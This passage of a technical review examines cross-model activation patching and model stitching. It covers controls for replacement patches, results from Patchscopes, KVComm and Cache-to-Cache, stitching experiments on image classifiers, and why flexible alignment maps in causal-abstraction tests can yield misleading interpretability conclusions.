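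A similar problem affects the control with activations from a different question. It scored 0.59%, compared with 0.76% for activations from the right question, a difference of less than one answer in 396. On a subset of 383 questions where every activation had a proper mismatched partner, the control scored 0.52%. Zhang and Xin take the control's low score to show that the translated activations carry something specific to the question, but that would require the right question's activations to do clearly better, and they did not. Question-specific content may still have got through, since a receiver this disrupted might be unable to use it. A wrong-prompt control cannot show whether it did when the real patch already scores near zero.

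A graded measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, might have separated the right question's activations from the wrong question's, because that probability can change long before the model writes the answer.

Zhang and Xin count the three runs on each question as separate evidence, which also makes their intervals a little too narrow. Translated activations and all zeros both lowered the score by 8.59 points, but the interval is 3.2 points wide for the translated activations, which had three runs, and 5.6 for the zeros, which had one. The main result still holds because the drop is larger than the width of either interval.

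### Questions that reach the receiver only through the patch

Hiding the question from the receiving model is a cleaner way to test for content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) does this with three decoder-only models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. A small neural network maps activations between the models' middle layers.

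Retrieval went well. With 20 test questions, the translated activation was nearest to its native partner in 9 or 10 cases for every pair of models, where chance would give 1. An untrained network of the same shape managed 1 to 3. (A fourth model, FLAN-T5, reads text in both directions, and translation into it was at chance.)

In the patching test, the receiver's prompt was just "Answer:". The translated activation replaced the last token's activation at a middle layer, and the receiver generated 25 tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit then ran the receiver on this text, averaged its activations, and checked whether the nearest of the 20 questions was the one given to the source. The control used the translated activation of a different question. Each pair of models had 30 trials, from 10 questions with 3 random seeds each.

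| Source and receiver | Retrieval | Patch, right question | Patch, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The one success passes the significance test he fixed in advance. The two conditions differed in seven trials, always in the expected direction, which has a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)^7 ≈ 0.016 by chance. Correcting for the three pairs gives 0.047. But the test treats the 30 trials as independent, and trials that repeat the same question with different seeds are not. The seven trials could come from as few as three questions, in which case counting by question would give 2 × (1/2)^3 = 0.25.

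The translated activation also seems to convey something closer to a topic than to a question. When the source model had read "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about the wheels of a bicycle produced text about how many legs animals have. This would be useful for steering, but a patch meant to replace the receiver's own activation needs to convey more than the topic.

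Cárdenas Piepereit lists several possible reasons for the failures with Mistral-7B, including its size, its lack of instruction tuning, a poor choice of layer and its compression to 4-bit weights. He tested none of them. Compression is an unlikely reason by itself, since Phi-3-mini was compressed in the same way. The term "architecture-dependent" in the title is a bold reading of the pattern, since success and failure both occurred among decoder-only models and there were only two receivers.

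A simpler possibility is that Mistral-7B cannot pick up a question from one vector at that token and layer, even if the vector is its own. Patching in translated activations cannot rule this out, and the study has no condition that patches in Mistral-7B's own activation for the question. The map may also be at a disadvantage because the study seems to have fitted it to averages over all of a question's tokens, while the patch writes the result into a single token, where Mistral-7B would never normally have an average.

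### Controls for a replacement patch

Between them, the two studies show which controls a replacement patch needs.

| What the patch writes in | What it tests | Zhang and Xin | Cárdenas Piepereit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver's activation from the same run | Whether overwriting is harmless in itself | Yes | No |
| The receiver's native activation for the source's prompt | Whether this place can take in the content at all | Yes (the prompts are identical) | No |
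| A translated activation from the wrong prompt | Whether the content matters | Yes, but at the floor | Yes |
| A random vector of native length | Whether any vector would do | Yes | No |
| A native activation at the translated length | Whether length alone does the damage | No | No |

The native activation for the source's prompt is the most useful of these because it shows the best result to expect from a translated one. If patching in the native activation fails, the problem is the patch location or the prompt rather than the map. If it works but the translated activation fails, the problem is either the map or what the source computed.

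Separating those last two also requires the source model's own score. Suppose Pythia-160M can answer only 1% of the questions by itself. A perfect translation of its activations should then produce about the same score, since Chen and colleagues' stitched models never beat the smaller model of their pair. Zhang and Xin did not include a condition in which Pythia-160M answers alone, so some of the collapse could be due to the source model's own inability to answer the questions.

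### Patching to read an activation

Replacing activations across models has worked better when the aim is only to find out what an activation contains. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) patches an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it. For example, the prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ends with "x". The patch overwrites the activation at "x", and the model continues with a description of what the new activation represents.

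Within one model, patching shows how the model identifies a name over its first few layers. One experiment used the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. When the activation came from the first two layers, the patched model described a country in the United Kingdom. With the activation from layer 5, it described the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with the one from layer 6, it described Diana herself.

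They then used affine maps to patch activations from smaller models into larger ones of the same family. Descriptions of Vicuna 7B's activations were generally better when Vicuna 13B wrote them. With Pythia, the larger model was worse at the task to begin with, and patching into it did not help as much. In another test, they prompted the larger model to repeat the token it found and counted the answer as correct if it matched the smaller model's own next-token prediction. At the best combination of layers, the answer was correct in about 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia.

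So a translated activation can replace a native one and convey its content, even between Pythia models. But the task is much easier than Zhang and Xin's, because the patch overwrites only one token, the rest of the prompt stays native, and the receiver has to identify only a single word. Patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best, possibly because many layers remain to process the vector.

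Reading an activation also requires less information from it than the output suggests. If the patch conveys only the name Diana, the receiving model can add the biography from what it learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that a good description does not guarantee that the activation held everything the description contains.

They also note that after any patch at a single token, tokens the model writes later can still attend to what the overwritten token held in the layers before the patch. When they patched in Paris Hilton's activation from layer 7 or later, Vicuna 13B began to explain that x is a placeholder for a variable. The same could happen with "Answer:" in Cárdenas Piepereit's test.

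### Replacing only the last token

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, propose replacement as a way for two models to exchange information without text. Their method overwrites the activation of the receiver's last prompt token at layer 26 with the source model's. In one test, the source reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver must name the country Alice is in. When both models were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, the receiver was right 78% of the time. It scored 84% when it could read both texts, 69% when the source sent it a written message, and 0% with no communication.

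This result shows that overwriting the last token's activation isn't always destructive. Ramesh and Li suggest that the earlier tokens already hold most of what the receiver needs from its own prompt. But the two models are identical, so the result doesn't test translation.

They also report gains between different models, which are harder to interpret. An activation has 4,096 numbers in the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, and 3,072 in the source, Llama-3.2-3B. They overwrote 3,072 of the receiver's numbers with the source's raw ones, without a map, and kept the other 1,024. Both models read the same question. The receiver's accuracy on college biology rose from 50% to 78%, although the source alone scored 11%. They also copied raw activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B into Llama-3.2-3B. These two models' coordinates should have nothing in common, but accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58% to 75%.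 The Qwen model alone scored 20%.

It is doubtful that knowledge moved from source to receiver in these cases. The biology questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Overwriting the last prompt token may simply have changed how the receiver began its reply. In several of the printed examples, the patched model works through numbered steps and the unpatched one does not. Patching in a random vector or an activation from another question would test this explanation, but Ramesh and Li did neither.

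Compared with raw copying, adding a linear map fitted by squared error on 3,072 sentences of web text raised accuracy on four of seven tests and lowered it on three. Fitting the map on mathematics problems instead raised accuracy on other mathematics problems from 66% to 78%. Each test had only 100 questions, so this gain is suggestive, but it is consistent with the importance of the fitting text for steering vectors.

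Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, retested the method on pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base, where no map should be necessary. The source read a passage and the receiver read only the question. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer:

| Pair and test | No communication | Last token replaced | Source's keys and values added | Receiver reads everything |
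|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Falcon, HotpotQA | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Llama, investment tips | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, investment tips | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Falcon, investment tips | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Replacement did worse than no communication on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and helped two of the three pairs with the investment tips. On the question about Alice's country, it scored 0.00 for all three pairs. Shi and colleagues report similar trends for their other pairs, which include two copies of the same model. It isn't clear why Ramesh and Li's results are so much better.

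The better alternative in the table uses the keys and values, the vectors that each attention layer stores for every token so that later tokens can look them up. Shi and colleagues took them from 70% of the source's layers and put them in front of the receiver's own, so the receiver could attend to the passage without losing anything. Replacing the last token's activation erases the receiver's own summary of the question, and Shi and colleagues found that the last token matters most in later layers. A replacement patch can therefore fail because of what it erases, even if the map is perfect.

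### Training the map for the receiver's use

Zhang and Xin conclude that a useful map should be trained on how well the receiver can use its output. *Cache-to-Cache* does this with keys and values. A neural network called a fuser reads the stored keys and values of both models and computes a correction to the receiver's. Both models stay frozen, and the training adjusts the fuser so that the receiver predicts the right next token. The first tests passed information from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B. The table averages accuracy over four multiple-choice benchmarks, on which guessing would score 25%:

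| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5% |
| Translated keys and values replace the receiver's | 20.7% |
| Fuser's output added to the receiver's | 44.9% |
| The same, with a learned gate for each layer | 48.0% |
| The same, with the receiver as its own source | 46.4% |

Replacing the native keys and values outright scored below chance, while keeping them and adding a correction scored 24 points higher. Apparently, training for the receiver's use was not enough, and keeping the native keys and values made most of the difference, though the replacement version may also have had a simpler network. It is therefore doubtful that a better training objective alone would have made the Pythia patch work.

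In the last row, accuracy rose by 9.5 points with a second copy of the receiver as the source, compared with 11.0 points with a different model. Most of the gain therefore comes from the fuser, which has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver.

A stronger source model gives better evidence of transfer. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-0.6B scored 41% alone and 60% with keys and values from Qwen3-4B, which scores 87%. A more complex fuser raised the 60% to 81%. A gain of that size must come largely from the source, but it doesn't show that the models share a line of reasoning, since the fuser could learn to extract the source's chosen answer and pass it on.

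The fused keys and values are also not drop-in substitutes for native ones. When only some of the prompt's tokens were fused, accuracy first fell as their share grew, and began to recover only as it approached half. The receiver did best when all the tokens were fused, which is what the fuser was trained to produce. This is a problem for an experimenter who wants to patch one token at one layer and interpret the result.

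### Why stitched language models survive

Chen and colleagues' stitched models also replace every activation at a layer, yet they still predict text tolerably well. The model stitched from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M had a loss 0.85 higher than Pythia-160M's own. Zhang and Xin did much the same with the next two sizes of Pythia, but the model that received the translated activations no longer produced answers.

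The fitting target doesn't explain the difference. Both maps come from direct matching, and neither saw the receiver's output during training.

Normalisation might explain the result in Pythia-410M. Chen and colleagues matched unnormalised activations, so their map had to learn each activation's norm as well as its direction. Zhang and Xin's map learned only directions, and the norm was set afterwards. If rescaling gave every token the same norm, it would be badly wrong for any token whose native activation is unusually large, which is likely to be the first token. Cárdenas Piepereit found that the first token's activation is disproportionately large in his decoder-only models, and that overwriting it destroyed attention for the rest of the text, so he patched a later token instead. Leaving the first token's native activation in place would be an easy test of whether the same thing happened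 in Pythia-410M.

The metric could also explain much of this. Next-token loss is an average over all the tokens of ordinary text, many of which are easy to guess from the last few words. A rise of 0.85 means that the correct token typically gets 2.3 times less probability. If every token of a three-token answer were affected equally, the whole answer would be about 13 times less likely (2.34 cubed). A greedy decoder, which always picks the most probable token, would then often write something else. So a patched model could have an acceptable loss and still give almost no correct answers.

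The pairs also differ in model size and in how the layers were chosen. Chen and colleagues measured similarity, while Zhang and Xin used relative depth. None of these explanations has been tested directly. The metric and the weak source seem the most likely, since neither requires a fault in the map, but a patch that scores no better than one from the wrong question suggests that something else went wrong too. Two measurements would narrow this down without training any new language model: the next-token loss of Zhang and Xin's patched receiver on ordinary text, and the score of Chen and colleagues' stitched Pythia on the multi-hop questions. Refitting Zhang and Xin's map to activations at their natural length would then test the normalisation.

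## Stitched models that work although their representations differ

In the Pythia experiment, a map fitted well but the resulting model didn't work. A stitched model can also work well even though its two halves represent quite different things, so a working stitch doesn't by itself show that the map has carried the source's features across.

### The stitching inference

The argument for stitching is that if a stitched model with a simple map performs about as well as the receiver alone, the source's activations must carry the same information as the receiver's own, and the map has only changed its form.

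Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether separately trained image classifiers really differ or only appear to. They joined parts of different networks into "Franken-CNNs" and counted two representations as equivalent if the hybrid performed as well as the originals. They also explained why the map between representations has to be simple. If the source's activation determines the input image, some function always converts that activation into the receiver's, because one could rebuild the image and run the receiver's early layers on it. Finding a map is therefore informative only if the map is restricted, for example to linear functions.

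Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the idea into a measurement:

stitching penalty = lowest loss of the stitched model over all allowed maps − loss of the receiver alone

They contrast a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every network ends up with its own incompatible internal representations, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. Their results favoured the second. They used ResNets, a standard kind of convolutional image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Stitching two networks that started from different random weights lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. On the larger ImageNet collection, stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them lowered it by at most 5. Stitching from an untrained network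 gave poor accuracy, especially at later layers, so the map alone doesn't explain the good results.

Bansal and colleagues consider it an advantage that stitching ignores useless features. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to an activation lowers its CKA similarity to other activations, while a stitch can discard them. But a stitch also discards any other information that the task doesn't require, and ten-way classification requires very little.

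### Distant layers

Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every layer to every other, in all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Each source layer worked well with nearly all the receiver layers that came proportionally earlier, so a late layer of one network could replace an early layer of another. The team had expected each source layer to fit only one or two receiver layers at a similar depth. Untrained networks mostly failed, as before.

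They offer two explanations. Networks may keep most of the detail about an image all the way through, or the stitch may give the receiver activations quite unlike its usual ones that still lead to the right class, which they call the hacking hypothesis. To test this hypothesis, they also trained stitches by direct matching and compared how far each kind of stitch's outputs were from the receiver's own activations. The task-trained stitches' outputs were usually further away, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

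### A layer that does not match itself

Balogh and Jelasity found much stronger evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with models of the same type differing only in their random starting weights, and measured the similarity of every pair of layers. When they used stitching, they measured similarity as the stitched model's accuracy relative to the receiver's.

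A layer should be most similar to itself under any sensible measure. A harder check is whether the most similar layer in another copy of the network is the corresponding one. The table shows how often the correct layer was the most similar under each measure. Chance is 1 in 8 for the ResNets, which have 8 blocks, and 1 in 12 for the transformers, which have 12.

| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
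|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching fails even the easy check. Some of the failures may be due to near-ties, since most stitches had excellent accuracy and small differences would then determine which pair scored highest. But a measure that gives nearly every pair of layers a top score is not very useful either. Direct matching's perfect score is not very impressive, because the identity map fits a layer to itself with no error. On the harder check with transformers, direct matching scored by accuracy was barely better than chance.

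To see what the stitches were doing, Balogh and Jelasity built a detector for off-distribution activations at each receiver layer. The detector is a separate classifier that takes that layer's activations as input. They trained it on native activations for CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it to give a different energy to activations for unrelated images. The energy is computed from the classifier's logits z_k:

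energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

They then used AUC to measure how well this number separates translated activations from native ones. With task-loss matching, the separation was almost perfect for many pairs of layers, although the stitched models kept excellent accuracy. This happened even when they stitched some layers to themselves. Training there started from the identity map, which was already perfect, and moved away from it to gain a little on the task. With direct matching, the translated activations looked off-distribution only when the stitched model had low accuracy.

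Later work casts doubt on Balogh and Jelasity's view that task-loss matching is still a good way to show that two representations are *not* compatible. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, at layer 2 of 24. Training the stitch on the task alone gave 25.1% accuracy. Starting from a stitch fitted by direct matching gave 33.1%, and starting from one trained to reproduce the receiver's final features gave 51.7%. The two halves were the same each time, so the low scores came from the training, not from incompatible representations.

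### Colours, birdsong and noise

A stitch could produce odd activations and still pass on the right information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with sources they knew to be wrong.

One ResNet-18 learned to recognise handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colour varied at random, and another learned only from plain squares of colour. The colour network's early layers were then stitched into the digit network and tested on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The digit network scored 97.8% on these images alone and 99.9% with the colour network's early layers. Because the colour network's activations might contain traces of the digit's shape, the experiment was repeated with plain colours and no digits as input, a label for each colour, and a receiving network trained on greyscale digits. Accuracy was 100% at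 every layer tested.

Next, they replaced the source network with random vectors. They drew one vector for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and trained a stitch from these vectors into the receiver. This also worked, for both the digit network and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of this and other stitches into larger networks at six depths. "Stylized" is a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altured textures, so it has to rely on shape. The last column is the receiver's own accuracy, measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs for the Stylized network and on their own tasks for the others.

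| Source and receiver | Earliest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Latest | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

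The Stylized network never worked as a source for the ImageNet network, probably because the Stylized network separates the classes less well. However, noise did better than any real network in the table.

Most of these experiments train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge is a departure from the usual method. The experiments show what a stitch can do, but they don't measure how often ordinary stitches do it. The first experiment with coloured digits is closer to normal practice, because both networks can solve the stitch's training task.

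The same work also undermines the idea that a source must have better representations than the receiver to improve it. The colour network improved the digit network, and the digit network raised the colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, but they can't both have the better representations. Stitching the digit network into itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch itself adds some ability. Mai and colleagues control for this by inserting the same trainable map into each network alone. Their combined models still did better than these controls, which suggests that the two large image models contribute different strengths.

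### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues' explanation is that the source's activations only need to form a well-separated cluster for each class. It is easy to see why. Suppose the source has three tight clusters with centres (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pick any three points t₁, t₂ and t₃ that the receiver's later layers assign to classes 1, 2 and 3. The affine map with

b = t₁, W = [t₂ − t₁, t₃ − t₁]

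where the brackets list the columns of W, sends each centre to its chosen point. Nothing here depends on what the clusters represent. Any of the six ways of assigning clusters to classes works equally well. This fits another of Smith and colleagues' results, in which they stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch learned this too, especially in later layers.

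An affine map from d dimensions can send up to d + 1 centres to any chosen targets if the centres are affinely independent, as random vectors almost always are. A map from a layer with hundreds of dimensions can therefore easily send ten class centres to their targets, although in a ResNet the same matrix has to serve every position in the image, which makes the problem somewhat harder. If the map's matrix is W, a point displaced by e from its centre lands displaced by We from the target, so the clusters must be tight enough for their points to land within the receiver's region for that class. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise clusters out, the accuracy of the stitch fell.

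Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out what a perfect stitch does prove. If the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of their input, a stitch with no penalty exists exactly when

I(receiver's activation; Y | source's activation) = 0

where Y is the task's answer and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In words, once you know the source's activation, the receiver's own would tell you nothing more about Y. (The proof allows maps of any complexity.) This is true of the clustered noise, since each cluster identifies its label perfectly. So the stitching inference holds for information about the answer, and fails for information about anything else in the input. *KLAS* (2026), which uses stitching to build efficient networks, states the careful version: a working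 stitch implies that the source has enough information relevant to the task.

A good stitch from one representation to another also doesn't show that a good stitch exists in the other direction. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself is the map, but the output may have lost information that the input had. Claiming that two representations are equivalent, even for a single task, therefore requires a good stitch in each direction.

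### Stricter stitches

One response is to fit the map by direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity recommend as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing behaviour. The scores from direct matching correlated strongly with functional differences in two further tests (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98).

Direct matching doesn't solve Smith and colleagues' problem, though. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source model on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class, then stitched it into a normal CIFAR-10 classifier. Every objective they tried, including direct matching, gave high similarity in the deep layers, probably because a classifier's late activations are clustered by class. If 95% of the variance in those activations lies between classes, a map that transfers only the class reaches an R² of 0.95 by direct matching.

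Training the map to match the receiver's later activations addresses a different failure. Mai and colleagues found that direct matching left a tiny error at the stitch but a much larger one in the receiver's final features, especially when the stitch was in an early layer. Training the map on the final features reduced the error there, while the error at the stitch stayed small. This would be worth trying on maps like Zhang and Xin's, which fit well but then fail. However, a low error in later activations still doesn't show which features the source used. Athanasiadis and colleagues' own version of the objective also gave high similarity to the source that relied on added pixels.

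Their solution, invariance-aware stitching, is to change the training images:

1. Take an ordinary image x and record the source's activation at the stitch.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the source gives it almost the same activation. Call the result x′.
3. Train the stitch on the x′ images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the stitched model on ordinary images.

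Suppose the source responds only to the added pixels. Then x′ can be a noisy image that shares nothing with a cat photo x except those pixels. The source responds to both images in the same way, but the receiver doesn't detect a cat in x′, so the stitch learns to turn the source's "cat" activation into something else. On real photos, the stitched model's outputs then differ from the receiver's. If both networks relied on the same features, the receiver would respond to x′ as it does to x, and training would produce the usual stitch. The training target has to be the receiver's response, because x and x′ have the same correct label, which would hide the difference.

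With this method, the similarity of the pixel-reading source to the receiver quickly fell to chance. The sources also ranked in a sensible order, with the receiver itself most similar, followed by a copy trained from a different random initialization, a network first trained without labels, and the pixel-reading source. In another test, only the images used for stitching contained pixels that encoded the class, so neither network had learned to use them. Ordinary stitches still used these pixels, while invariance-aware ones mostly did not.

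A low score is harder to interpret. The x′ images are unlike anything the receiver saw in training, and ordinary networks have peculiar blind spots, so two networks could respond differently to x′ and still use much the same features on real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity to check theirs against, and no single objective was best for every architecture. The method would also need some adapting for language models, because tokens can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

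### What a working stitch says about a patch

A replacement patch through a learned map supports the same kind of conclusions as a stitch. If the receiver no longer behaves correctly, the patch left out something it needs. Correct behaviour shows that the patch supplied enough for the receiver to get the scored answer right, but the map may not have carried over the source's features.

The John-and-Mary task has two possible answers, so a map trained on task loss needs only two separable clusters in the source, one for each answer. The patch could succeed even if the source computes the name in a completely different way from the receiver.

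The noise experiment suggests an easy control. Researchers can assign a random vector to each answer, make noisy copies of it, and fit the map from these copies instead of from the source's activations. If the patch works equally well on new examples, the original success is not evidence of anything in the source's features beyond the answer itself.

It can be easy to read too much into a stitched model that works, even one built without a map. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes language models that combine the early layers of a base checkpoint with the late layers of its fine-tuned version, or the reverse, to find where a change in their judgements about authorship arises. The early layers were enough to carry the difference into the other network, but, as the paper points out, this doesn't by itself show that those layers compute it.

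### From class labels to language

Nearly all the evidence against stitching comes from image classifiers, and a stitched language model should be less likely to work when the representations differ. A label from ten classes holds at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold up to 15.6, and a text has many tokens. An affine map from a 768-dimensional residual stream can place at most 769 cluster centres freely, far fewer than the number of contexts a language model must distinguish. The noise trick should therefore fail when the test is predicting ordinary text.

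Almudévar and Ortega's theory supports this. They prove that two representations equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser version of it, but not the other way round. On images with 100 classes grouped into 20 larger ones, stitches scored higher on the 20 than on the 100, with rare exceptions. Predicting the next token over varied text is a far more detailed task than either. Direct matching, which Chen and colleagues used for their language models, also leaves less room for hacking. Their low next-token losses, where they occur, are therefore better evidence of shared information than high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

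This protection disappears when the test is narrow. Patching experiments often score a choice between two names or four options, so the output is again a class label, however large the vocabulary. Realistic output doesn't show that the representations match either. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothes to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, and the stitched model produced recognisable digits. Similarly, a stitched language model could write fluent text that depends little on its source model's input.

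## Patches that cause effects the receiver would not produce itself

A patch can change a model's output exactly as predicted and still mislead researchers about how the model works. The later layers respond to any vector they receive, including vectors that ordinary text never produces, and sometimes the response happens to match the prediction. Most of the evidence for this problem comes from patches within a single model. Patches through a learned map have the same problem, and the map also introduces translation errors.

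### A patch that joins two unrelated directions

Many patches overwrite only part of an activation. To patch along a direction d of length 1, one takes an activation from another prompt (the donor) and matches its component along d:

h_patched = h + ((h_donor − h)·d) d

Researchers often find the direction d by training it to produce the effect they predicted. In *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this training can succeed for the wrong reason. The trained direction can combine a direction that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with one they call dormant, which would affect the output if it changed but normally stays constant.

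Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose part of an activation has coordinates (u, v). On ordinary inputs, u is 1 or −1 depending on the right answer, and v is always 0. The later layers compute

output = a + 2v

where a is also 1 or −1 depending on the right answer, but comes from another part of the activation. The network therefore gets its answer from a. It ignores u, and v never moves. Now take a prompt whose answer is 1 and a donor whose answer is −1, and leave a alone:

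| What the patch overwrites | Patched (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| u | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| v | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Both u and v | (−1, 0) | 1 |

The donor differs from the original by (−2, 0), so the patch along the diagonal adds (−1, −1). This pushes v to a value it never has, and the output becomes exactly the donor's. However, the network does not store its answer along the diagonal. In the last row, overwriting both coordinates copies more of the donor but has no effect. A useful check is therefore to overwrite a larger subspace that contains the fitted direction.

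Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such patches are not necessarily misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a network's real representation of a variable need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. For example, a network could write its answer along (3, 4)/5 while later layers read only v. A patch along that direction also has a part with no effect and a part that produces the whole effect, but it describes the network correctly. So showing that a patch uses ignored directions does not show that it is misleading. The two examples differ in whether v changes on ordinary inputs, which one can measure.

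### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The algorithm has an intermediate variable. In the John-and-Mary task, for example, it could record whether the giver is the first or the second person named. An alignment map φ rewrites the model's activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to this variable. The test is then:

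1. Run the model on a base prompt and a donor prompt, and apply φ to both activations.
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base activation with the donor's.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the model's remaining layers carry on.
4. Run the algorithm on the base prompt with its variable set to the donor's value, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. The usual method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains φ to raise this accuracy while the model stays frozen, and normally restricts φ to rotations. DAS is a form of task-loss matching with the algorithm's output as the target.

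Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
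- The network has enough neurons, computed in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Since an activation identifies its input, φ can effectively look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and return an activation that leads to the required output. Lenc and Vedaldi restricted their stitches for much the same reason. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

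Their experiments suggest that the last condition matters little in practice. They tried to align the John-and-Mary algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using invertible neural networks as alignment maps. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learn the task, but the algorithm aligned with models of every size. It aligned perfectly with models whose weights were still random, and somewhat less well with the two smallest models after training. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer alignment map had near-perfect accuracy at every step, including before training, while a rotation came close to that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

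Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, rotations aligned an algorithm for the task well with the early layers but much less well with the third. This difference disappeared with a non-linear map.

Testing the map on new material was the best defence in these experiments. When the training and test prompts for the John-and-Mary task had no names in common, the learned map failed on the test prompts. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will generalise.

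### When gender controls verb number

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, but it can still connect unrelated directions. *Parasite Features* gives the deliberately absurd example of a rule that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent English model follows this rule, so a sound test should reject it.

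With an invertible linear map, a patch on one coordinate has the form

h_patched = h + (r·(h_donor − h)) w

The patch reads the difference between the prompts along a direction r and writes it along a direction w. These directions are the same if the map is a rotation, but a general linear map only requires that r·w = 1. The patch can therefore read a difference in gender and write it as a change in verb number.

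Suppose that u represents gender, with values between −5.5 and −4.5 for masculine subjects and between 4.5 and 5.5 for feminine ones. Suppose also that v controls the verb, and the model writes "is" when v is below −1 and "are" when v is above 1. All the subjects are singular, so v lies between −3 and −2. If r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.75), patching a feminine donor at (5, −2.5) into a masculine prompt at (−5, −2.5) adds (10, 7.5). The result is (5, 5), so the model writes "are". When the donor and the prompt both have feminine subjects, their values of u differ by at most 1, so patching changes v by at most 0.75 and the verb stays singular.

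This works whenever one direction separates the two groups of inputs, another direction (not parallel to it) controls the output, and

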